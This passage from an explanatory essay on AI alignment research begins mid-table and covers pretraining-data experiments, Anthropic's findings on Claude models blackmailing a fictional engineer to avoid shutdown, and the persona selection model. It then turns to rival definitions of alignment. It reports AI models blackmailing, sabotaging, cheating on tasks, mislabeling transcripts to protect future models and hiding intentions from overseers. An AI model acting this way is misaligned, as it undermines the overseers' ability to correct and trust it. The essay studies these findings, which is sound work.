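| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% shows only that the model lost a weak preference for the better answer. The score did not rise on the held-out questions. The good documents had a much larger effect, which carried over to new questions.

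The filtered model provides the most direct evidence that what people have already written about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed ordinary technical writing about machine learning as well as stories about killer robots, so the result doesn't show which kind of text was responsible.

The good documents' advantage survived post-training and further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. Strangely, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI ended up better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

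The timing of the documents also mattered. In another version, the team added the documents about bad AI only at the end, where they made up half of the last billion tokens before post-training. That model chose the misaligned answer 74% of the time on the covered questions and 68% on the held-out ones. After post-training, it still did so 43% and 38% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. This is better evidence that descriptions of bad AI can cause bad choices, although these descriptions were far more concentrated than they are in ordinary web text.

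Other results limit what we can conclude about fiction from the experiment. Adding only stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much worse than adding documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The stories may have contained too little about AI, or small models may be unable to apply a lesson from such a story to a question about shutdown. The successful documents also closely resembled the test.

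The good documents also didn't protect a model from later harmful training. After training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless extreme sports advice, all the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The experiment tested only what small models chose on a questionnaire. They weren't capable enough to carry out complicated plans, and their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning that rewards a model for completing a task.

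### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models in more realistic situations. In earlier tests of agentic misalignment, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude safe might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

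The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but the tests gave the model tools and let it act. The researchers say Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by behaving as an AI character might. They think it "most likely" learned what to expect of such characters from science fiction.

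One test of this explanation changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when it was given a name other than Claude. This would make sense if safety training had shaped a particular character and the model partly dropped that character under another name. But the rate was still quite high when the name was Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

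The researchers also trained a model further, after pretraining, on stories about AI characters who behaved well and documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. None of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large, well-constructed set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

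Examples of good behaviour worked best when they included reasons. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on well-behaved responses to thousands of situations resembling the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, even though in these conversations the user faced the ethical problem and Claude gave advice.

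This is good evidence that training on better text can reduce blackmail, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused it, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. To test the cause directly, researchers would have to remove stories about bad AI from a large model's pretraining data and run the same scenarios. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data, but their models were small and could only answer questions.

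The evidence against the second explanation is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues reject it partly because a model without the new documents became better behaved during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only training tasks meant to make models harmless, so it can't rule out harm from training that rewards programming or other skills.

The researchers are cautious about how widely their remedy works. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, but they don't rule out failures in situations the tests would miss. They also don't claim that better stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They aren't sure which stories are needed, either. They wrote many about characters with good "mental health", such as the ability to manage self-criticism, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

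If Anthropic's explanation is right, blackmail has a human source, but not quite the one the reflection view describes. A story about a machine that refuses to be switched off may express the fear behind the divergence view rather than reflect social bias or serve anyone's profit. The model would then be copying human imagination while departing from what the stories' writers wanted and what its developers intended.

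### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah give a more general account of how a model could copy a character. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, because predicting a story or a conversation requires some grasp of what the people in it want and believe. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. They think it can be useful to speak of the Assistant's goals, much as readers speak of Hamlet's, without attributing goals to the network that produces the text.

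The account explains why training on a narrow task can have broad effects. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. To use invented numbers, suppose that a model gives a 90% chance to an honest programmer and a 10% chance to a malicious one. The honest programmer would deliberately leave a security hole in a piece of software 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After an example in which the Assistant leaves such a hole, the chance that it is malicious becomes:

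(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

A malicious character would do other harmful things too, so the model may start to recommend them. But if the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, both programmers would have written one, and the chance of malice would stay at 10%. This would explain why telling a model that cheating is allowed can stop the cheating from leading to other bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They think it would be too strong to say that all training works exactly like this calculation.

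One example looks very much like borrowed fiction. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, then let the model continue. The model said its goal was to make paperclips, the standard example from stories about AI takeover. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But the prompt had invited the model to invent a secret, so the example shows where the model found a goal, not that it had been pursuing one.

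Other evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers who trained GPT-4o on narrowly harmful examples found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger as the model became broadly misaligned. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. The researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a model's words and a story, because it connects the bad behaviour to a pattern the model also uses to represent human characters.

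### Behaviour that reinforcement learning creates

Marks and colleagues don't know how completely personas explain what AI systems do. At one extreme, the network might work like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. At the other, called the "masked shoggoth" after an alien monster, the network might have inscrutable aims and play the Assistant only while that serves them.

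Between these extremes, training might create a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, developers might train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics came up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would be telling the truth as far as it knew, but the system as a whole would still deceive the user, and someone who examined only the characters would miss the deception.

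Reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt that every goal comes from a human character. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, starting from random weights and without human examples. Neither these networks nor the CoastRunners agent learned from text, so their skill at pursuing a goal can't have come from a character in a text.

Language models first learn from human text, so they may reuse the characters they learned from it. Marks and colleagues expect this as long as developers reward behaviour that is plausible for a human-like character. Models may reuse these characters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, or train them for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once from sensor readings. The researchers hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially,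 but they think it could.

Imitation and reward can also combine in a single failure. In Anthropic's experiment on programming tasks, rewarding a model for cheating led to deception and sabotage as well. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), this wider misbehaviour disappeared when Anthropic's researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating on a task and being a bad character. The reward explains why the model cheated, while an association learned from human text seems to explain why cheating led to sabotage. Removing that association stops the spread, but the model is still likely to cheat if cheating earns a reward.

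## Does it help to say whom a system is aligned with, and how far?

If a model can copy people and defy them in the same act, it makes little sense to ask only whether it is aligned with human values. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the word "alignment". They compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an *empty signifier*, a term with no fixed meaning that people with different aims can all support. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is aligned with human values, because people can interpret "human values" as their own. But this vagueness also helps whoever has the power to choose the values for everyone else.

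Developers can't stay vague for long, because they have to tell raters what to look for. Kirk and colleagues separate the decision about what to ask from the decision about who defines the terms. Developers can ask a broad question, such as which answer is better, or a specific one, such as which is more honest. In either case, they can define "better" or "honest" in detailed guidelines or let each rater decide what the word means. A rater who disagrees with the company's definition has made a mistake, whereas disagreement among raters who use their own definitions is information about what people think. Some researchers combine the two views. Ziegler and colleagues called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, described disagreement between raters as "noise".

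Smart and colleagues found that RLHF papers rarely specify whose values they refer to. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, found the same problem in a broader review of over 400 papers, many of which referred only to humans in general. Several writers have tried to be more specific by defining alignment as a relation between a system and a named *principal*, the person or body it is supposed to serve.

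### Alignment with an operator's intent

In his 2018 essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition, under which a system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is now known as *intent alignment*. He compares the system to a willing human assistant. If she buys her employer apples because she thinks he likes them, she is aligned with him even if he prefers oranges. Teaching her his tastes would make her more useful without making her more aligned.

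The definition therefore covers a system's motives, but not its competence or what the operator ought to want. Christiano left those problems out because he thought most of them were much less urgent and would need different methods. He also admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what it means for a machine to try, and the meaning of "what the operator wants" is even less clear.

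The chatbot that wrote the shopkeeper's fake review could be aligned with him in this sense, which is why *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) warns that following an operator's intent doesn't guarantee alignment with public values.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anyone else, and *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. The two differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who didn't agree to them and aren't compensated. Social alignment doesn't require eliminating externalities. A system that displaces some workers may still be worth using, as long as someone has weighed their losses.

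Weighing the losses requires a rule for combining different people's interests. Suppose that a company can choose between three feeds, with these invented effects on each group's welfare:

| Feed | Company | Users | Everyone else | Total | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by clicks | 9 | 4 | −5 | 8 | −5 |
| Friends' posts first | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Calm posts first | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

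Direct alignment with the company favours clicks. A utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's welfare, favours friends' posts. A rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to the worst-off group, favours calm posts. Naming "society" as the principal therefore leaves open which rule to use.

Korinek and Balwit don't expect society to agree on a single ranking of outcomes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few reasonable conditions, no method can always turn individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society unless one person dictates it. They therefore ask only that a system respect the comparisons on which people generally agree. In the example, if the company's owners are a tiny part of the population, nearly everyone prefers friends' posts to clicks, so a feed ranked by clicks is socially misaligned. But users and everyone else disagree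 about whether friends' posts or calm posts are better, so this standard doesn't determine which of those the feed should favor.

Larger groups usually agree on less, but Korinek and Balwit think nearly everyone in the world agrees on a few things, such as avoiding human extinction.

### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the *principal–agent problem* in economics. A principal, such as a company's owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who may have other goals and usually knows more about what is going on. On LaCroix's structural definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from the person's or one of them has information the other lacks. He describes three axes along which this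 can happen:

- *Objectives*: how well the quantity a system optimises captures what its principal wants.
- *Information*: how well people can observe, understand and check what the system does.
- *Principals*: whose interests count. LaCroix distinguishes *shareholders*, who build, regulate, use or profit from a system, from *stakeholders*, who are affected by it. The same person can be both.

His main example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers use records of past arrests. Those records measure where the police have been at least as much as where crimes happened. The program sends officers back to heavily policed neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and those arrests become training data. The residents are the most affected by the program and the least able to correct it.

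Fixing a system on one axis doesn't fix it on the others. The firm whose résumé screener learned from managers' past choices could train it to predict job performance instead. That would probably be a better objective, but rejected applicants still wouldn't know why. If the firm published exactly how the original screener works, everyone would see that it copies the managers' prejudices, but it would go on copying them. If the firm gave applicants a say in the design, they might disagree about what a fair score is, which would make the objective harder to specify.

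For the same reason, LaCroix doubts that a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's principles could be enough to align it. Even if people accepted the procedure, developers could still pick a poor proxy or keep the system too opaque for anyone to check.

He expects all this to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had a precise target and few people with competing interests in it, while a general-purpose chatbot has neither advantage.

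### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost?

LaCroix concludes that no complex system can be aligned in every respect with everyone who matters. He would instead ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. The firm may think that is good enough because it has plenty of others to choose from, but the rejected applicants are harmed by the error and may want a stricter standard.

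LaCroix argues that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle, although calling a system aligned "enough" suggests such a measurement. Measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective would require a formula for the true objective, and anyone who had that formula could use it to design a better proxy.

This goes too far, because people can measure particular faults without a complete formula for success. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic conditions to show how badly a hospital algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, and Gray Swan's tests measure how often models cheat. Measurements like these can show that a system is misaligned in some respect, but not that it is aligned in every other respect, so LaCroix is right that someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

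### Three systems under these definitions

Applied to the résumé screener, the click-trained feed and the deceptive agent, the definitions give different answers:

| System | Is it trying to do what its operator wants? | Does it have direct alignment? | Does it have social alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener trained on past choices | It is doubtful that it tries to do anything | Yes, if the firm wants those choices repeated; no, if it wants fair selection | No |
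| Feed trained on clicks | Also doubtful | Yes, if the company only wants engagement | No, if nearly everyone would prefer another feed |
| Agent that deceives people to avoid shutdown | No | No | Usually not |

Korinek and Balwit give two versions of an example in which a developer called Mark builds a feed to maximise engagement and it increases political polarisation. They call this a failure of social alignment if Mark finds out and carries on, but a failure of direct alignment if he is dismayed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The feed and its effects are the same in both versions, so people applying the definition have to know what the principal wants as well as who the principal is, and a company that profits from a harmful feed has good reason to say it is dismayed.

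In their résumé example, Ted wants a program that screens applicants without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't want the bias. It is also a failure of social alignment, since people generally agree that employers shouldn't discriminate.

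Christiano's definition barely applies to the screener because, as he notes, it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all for systems with very low capabilities. Someone who uses his definition can therefore deny that a biased screener is an alignment problem and still think the screener is unjust.

His definition best fits the deceptive agent. Such an agent could sincerely believe that its operator would want it to stay on, and its error would then be like the assistant's mistake about the apples. But an agent that hides what it is doing probably expects the operator to object. Disobedience isn't always bad for other people, though. When GPT-5.5 disobeyed a fictional company's founder by warning its investors, it was misaligned with the founder and arguably aligned with the investors.

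### What naming the principal settles

Some of the conflict between the reflection view and the divergence view disappears once we say whom a system is aligned with. The DAIR group mostly objects to systems that serve their owners at other people's expense, while Christiano fears systems that stop serving their owners. One company could make both kinds, so evidence that AI obeys its owners today doesn't refute Christiano, and evidence that it sometimes disobeys doesn't refute DAIR. The two concerns overlap, though, because a biased system can also go against its owner's wishes, as Ted's does.

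Naming the target of alignment would also keep people from blaming one project for another's faults. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, quotes Christiano's worry that companies will present extremely inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, and that people who find them frustrating will turn against alignment research in general. Casper shares this worry but rejects the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present uses.

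Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that two people can name the same principal and still disagree about what is supposed to be aligned. It could be a model's measurable behaviour on a task, with an ideal termed *task reliability*; a deployed system together with its social setting, with an ideal of *social judiciousness*; or the goals of a future system much more capable than people, with an ideal of *takeover avoidance*.

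These ideals can conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but Jha and colleagues suggest that the same improvement could help a misaligned model understand its situation and evade its overseers. Training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable could also teach it to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine how often the first trade-off occurs.

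The largest remaining disagreement is partly about facts. Jha and colleagues are right that no definition can settle how likely an AI takeover is. They also argue that because almost nobody wants a takeover, researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. That doesn't follow, because a researcher could think a takeover quite possible but see no useful way to prevent it, or believe that people already suffering harm have a stronger claim to help.

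### Do AI agents have values of their own?

LaCroix argues that one important difference between human and artificial agents is that a manager comes to the job with values, while an AI system has no inherent values, because its "values" are the objective functions that people program. On this account, an AI system's objective is misaligned only because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly.

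The evidence on goal misgeneralisation doesn't fit LaCroix's account. LaCroix writes that, from a system's point of view, the proxy is the objective. But nobody had made running to the right the CoinRun agent's objective, and it learned to do that anyway. Nor did anyone program Claude Opus 4.8 to mislabel transcripts in a way that protected future models. Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models develop coherent values of their own is more disputed, but the other two examples count against LaCroix's account even if that claim is wrong.

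Christiano had warned in his 2018 essay against equating a system's incentives with the objective that training optimises. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, but people don't generally set out to have as many descendants as possible.

Even when developers deliberately set a value, they may change others by accident. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) describes how steering a model towards certain values, with prompts or by adjusting features inside the network, shifts other values too.

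LaCroix could reply that "inherent" means only that the values don't come from outside human influence. Every disposition in these models does come from some combination of data, rewards and design. But a manager's values also come from sources such as parents and schools, and they are still the manager's own when the owner is away.

LaCroix's framework can work without the claim. He already places the problem of what a system has learned internally on the information axis, because developers can't see it. But that covers only half the problem, since developers who discovered a wrong goal would still have to remove it. It would be simpler to return to the economists' original model, in which the agent may have aims of its own. On the new evidence, AI is more like the human case than he allows, though the evidence doesn't show that a model's aims persist the way a manager's do.

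### A system that serves nobody

Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that a stereotypical bad case is a system that works at cross purposes to humanity. Its goal might be to have a lot of paperclips in the long run, while people want to flourish. Such a system is aligned with nobody. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it fails at both direct and social alignment, but describing it this way doesn't help anyone stop it.

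LaCroix's remedies only partly address systems that have goals of their own. Audits and incident reports could reveal such goals. Public consultation and stakeholder representation settle whose instructions a system should follow, which doesn't help if it follows no one's. LaCroix also wants people to be able to correct, contest and realign systems, but they may be unable to do so with the systems that worry Christiano.

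How much this matters depends on how likely such systems are. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes seriously the fear that training leaves alien drives behind. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. He argues that developers don't need to build AI with long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. A system with more limited aims could have some strange motives without causing a catastrophe.

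### Does control have to come first?

Many people who fear an AI takeover think questions about whose values to use can wait. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He says he would accept a powerful system that did a crucial engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. By that standard, moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree are irrelevant. Carlsmith writes that people who hold this view get frustrated when someone asks "aligned with whom?", because to them it sounds like fighting over a poisoned banana. He adds that the question can divide people and encourage them to race for control of AI.

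A participant in the forum debate *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argues that developers needn't resolve every human conflict before they make AI safe, because some improvements, such as saving someone dying of cancer, would please almost everyone.

The opposing argument is that making a system controllable without specifying whom it should serve gives power to whoever owns it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) imagine AGI that is aligned with some group, A. That alignment does not protect anyone outside A. If the system could overpower humanity on its own, members of A could also use it against everyone else.

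This danger disappears by definition if A includes every being whose interests matter morally. But alignment methods are general tools, and people who can train a system to serve everyone can often retrain it to serve themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can undo the safety training of current language models. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

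People who want to solve control first are right that nobody can use an AI system to entrench their own power unless it obeys them. If control fails completely, the question of who benefits from it never arises. But it doesn't follow that people can safely leave that question until later, because there may be little time between gaining control of a powerful system and using it.

Yudkowsky's own argument leaves almost no time. He thinks the first builders of AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Whoever did that would be deciding for everyone on Earth.

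Whom a system is aligned with also matters more if Yudkowsky is right that slightly wrong values become disastrous when a powerful system pursues them to the extreme. Carlsmith points out that people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Carlsmith expects that many people would do far better with such power than a machine that maximized paperclips. But anyone who argues that slight differences in values lead to disaster has to explain why this applies to machines and not to the people who control them.

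Alignment also comes in degrees, so developers may not have to choose between a system that defies its owners and one that obeys them in everything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope for enough alignment to prevent an AI takeover without making misuse easy, though they warn that partial alignment could bring both dangers at once. They distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system's goals match its owner's current goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the system's goals change with the owner's. A dynamically aligned system would follow an owner who became a tyrant. A statically aligned one might not, but it could also ignore an owner who realised that the original goals were a mistake.

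Developers already train chatbots to refuse some user requests. A much more capable system might refuse to help anyone seize power, including its owners. Someone would have to decide what counts as seizing power and prevent the owners from training the refusal away. Developers would therefore face the question of whose values to use while they were still working on control.

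## Does it help to aim at the values people endorse on reflection?

Developers who want a system to refuse harmful orders, even from its owners, need a standard for deciding which orders are harmful. One candidate is the values people endorse on reflection. People who reflect may reject prejudices they still act on, and they would presumably reject a machine that seized power from them. If so, the same standard could explain what is wrong with a system that copies human prejudices and with one that seizes power. But nobody can look up what people would endorse on reflection, and even a perfect record of it might not settle what a machine ought to do.

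### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers since David Hume have warned against inferring what people ought to do from what they actually do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) apply this warning to AI in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. Their example is the argument that few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise only describes behaviour. Philosophers often call this mistake the *naturalistic fallacy*, a phrase G. E. Moore coined in 1903.

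Someone could repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agree that this would make the argument valid, but they find the premise hard to accept. Most people cheat a little, and people don't want all the values they see in one another.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Mimetic alignment* copies human activity that bears on values, such as choices, survey answers and statements about right and wrong. *Anchored alignment* ties a machine's behaviour to things worth valuing for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored machine would be honest except in familiar cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

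Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair did much better by copying pedestrians who kept to the right, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. It behaved well because its designers had chosen a setting where people behaved well. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that developers who filter out bad examples are relying on their own ethical principles, and should state and defend them.

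The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks visitors whom a driverless car should save in a crash. It has collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. Its designers could avoid teaching cars racial prejudice by leaving race out of the questions. Kim and colleagues object that the result would no longer describe a culture accurately, because it omits the prejudice, and still wouldn't be an ethical standard, because it accepts people's other preferences without examining them. Counting votes doesn't solve the problem either, because a majority can be prejudiced, as when a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

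They propose a hybrid in which ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet, and observation establishes whether it meets them. One principle is that people must be able to rationally believe that their reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A thief who takes a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone did the same, the shop would install security and he couldn't get away with it.

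Suppose a driver wants to push into traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places other drivers expect this and make room, so it is acceptable there. A machine would have to learn the local custom by observation, but it would treat the custom as a fact about how people drive there, not as a moral authority.

The hybrid is only as good as its principles, which also include maximising utility and respecting autonomy. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to defend these principles in detail, and many philosophers reject at least one of them.

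The gap between "is" and "ought" is also a problem for endorsed values. What people would endorse on reflection is still a fact about people, so justifying a machine that follows those values requires the further premise that machines ought to follow them. That premise is much easier to accept than the premise that machines ought to copy people's conduct, but accepting it is still a moral choice. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, try to avoid such a choice by deriving five values from what humanity needs in order to exist: survival, survival across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that valuing extinction is absurd because extinction would leave nobody to value anything. But this shows only that valuing depends on people. The conclusion that people ought to survive also requires the premise that valuing ought to continue.

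### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the most ambitious proposal for aiming AI at the values people endorse on reflection, and one of the oldest. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

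Yudkowsky extends this from missing facts to flaws of character. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had developed further in the company of others.

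Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He proposed discounting wishes for three reasons: *spread*, when the extrapolation is unpredictable; *muddle*, when the person's wishes contradict one another; and *distance*, when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

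He wanted the wishes of our remote future selves to count more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Within two days of writing these rules, he had given them a smaller role, because he now saw the first version of the system as a way of asking humanity what should replace it and didn't want them to interfere.

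### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that this approach treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must guess, and they prefer to ask people instead. They define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend has a practical need for it to be open, but wanting a place where the two can talk intimately expresses a value.

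They tried their method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a son who wouldn't do his homework, and a third user wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what a good reply should take into account. If participants answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote up the value on a card, which they could edit.
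3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser.
4. When a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result is the *moral graph*. To find the wisest values, the team used PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, which also counts indirect support. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgements help D.

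The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and participants typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% said their own value had ended up in a fair position. The method may also give weight to experience, though the evidence for this covers only one value on one question. Among participants who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was what the team called "Informed Autonomy". As the team added more people's judgements, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

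The stories are the weakest part of the procedure. The team instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by showing other participants a story in which someone makes the opposite change.

### Rules instead of observations

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues that people are better at stating sensible rules than at following them. It calls alignment *empirical* if its target comes from observed behaviour and *prescriptive* if its target comes from rules set in advance.

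One such rule is *transitivity*, which means that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* should prefer *x* to *z*. People generally accept this rule but often break it when they face many options. A system that learned from their choices would reproduce these inconsistencies. Under a prescriptive method, the system would use transitivity to infer preferences from earlier answers and never ask about those pairs, so the recorded preferences could not be circular.

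This removes the contradiction without showing which answer was the mistake. Suppose a person really prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The system will rank *x* highest if it asks only about the first two preferences, and *y* highest if it asks only about the last two.

Rodemann and colleagues also report a small case study comparing two methods of choosing each next word in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. One method produced text that was statistically closer to human writing. The other scored better on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human evaluators found the second method's text more coherent 66% of the time, even though it was less like human writing. The case study illustrates how what people do can differ from what they endorse, though it doesn't concern morals.

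It also shows the limits of prescription, since the evidence that the formula was good came from the evaluators' preferences. Rodemann and colleagues allow for this. They mainly oppose building observed preferences into a model before deployment, and they favour using people's judgements to correct it afterwards. Rules of consistency also permit too much, because someone who always ranks one race above another has transitive preferences.

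### Aspirations and disagreement

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose rules with more moral content. They want developers to make competence the objective, subject to the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor and argue that developers can check each part of it against something other than popularity. For example, developers can compare forecasts with events, a business plan with how the business turns out, and a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. They use "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, not that every law is just.

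They explain why honesty has to be a constraint. Training on people's approval encourages flattery, so they prefer to train on results. But a system trained only on results may learn to tell kind lies, since patients who overestimate a treatment are more likely to stick with it. A large enough benefit could outweigh honesty if it were one goal among several, whereas a constraint rules out the lie whatever the benefit.

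The main alternative to a single target is *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to preserve people's disagreements. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms. For example, roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. Asked whether it is necessary, an *Overton* model would set out the range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* model would answer from whatever perspective someone had asked it to adopt. A *distributional* model would give each answer as often as the population does, so it would say yes about 30% of the time.

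Like the pluralists, Kazeev and Phan object to how RLHF treats minority views. They welcome pluralism on questions that no outside test can settle, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. They also want models to adapt to local languages, diets and date formats. But they reject a model that reproduces misogyny in proportion to how common it is in a population. They write that representing every group's prejudices merely "gives bias a menu". Sorensen and colleagues also exclude hateful and unreasonable answers, so the two sides disagree mostly about where the limits should come from and how prominent they should be.

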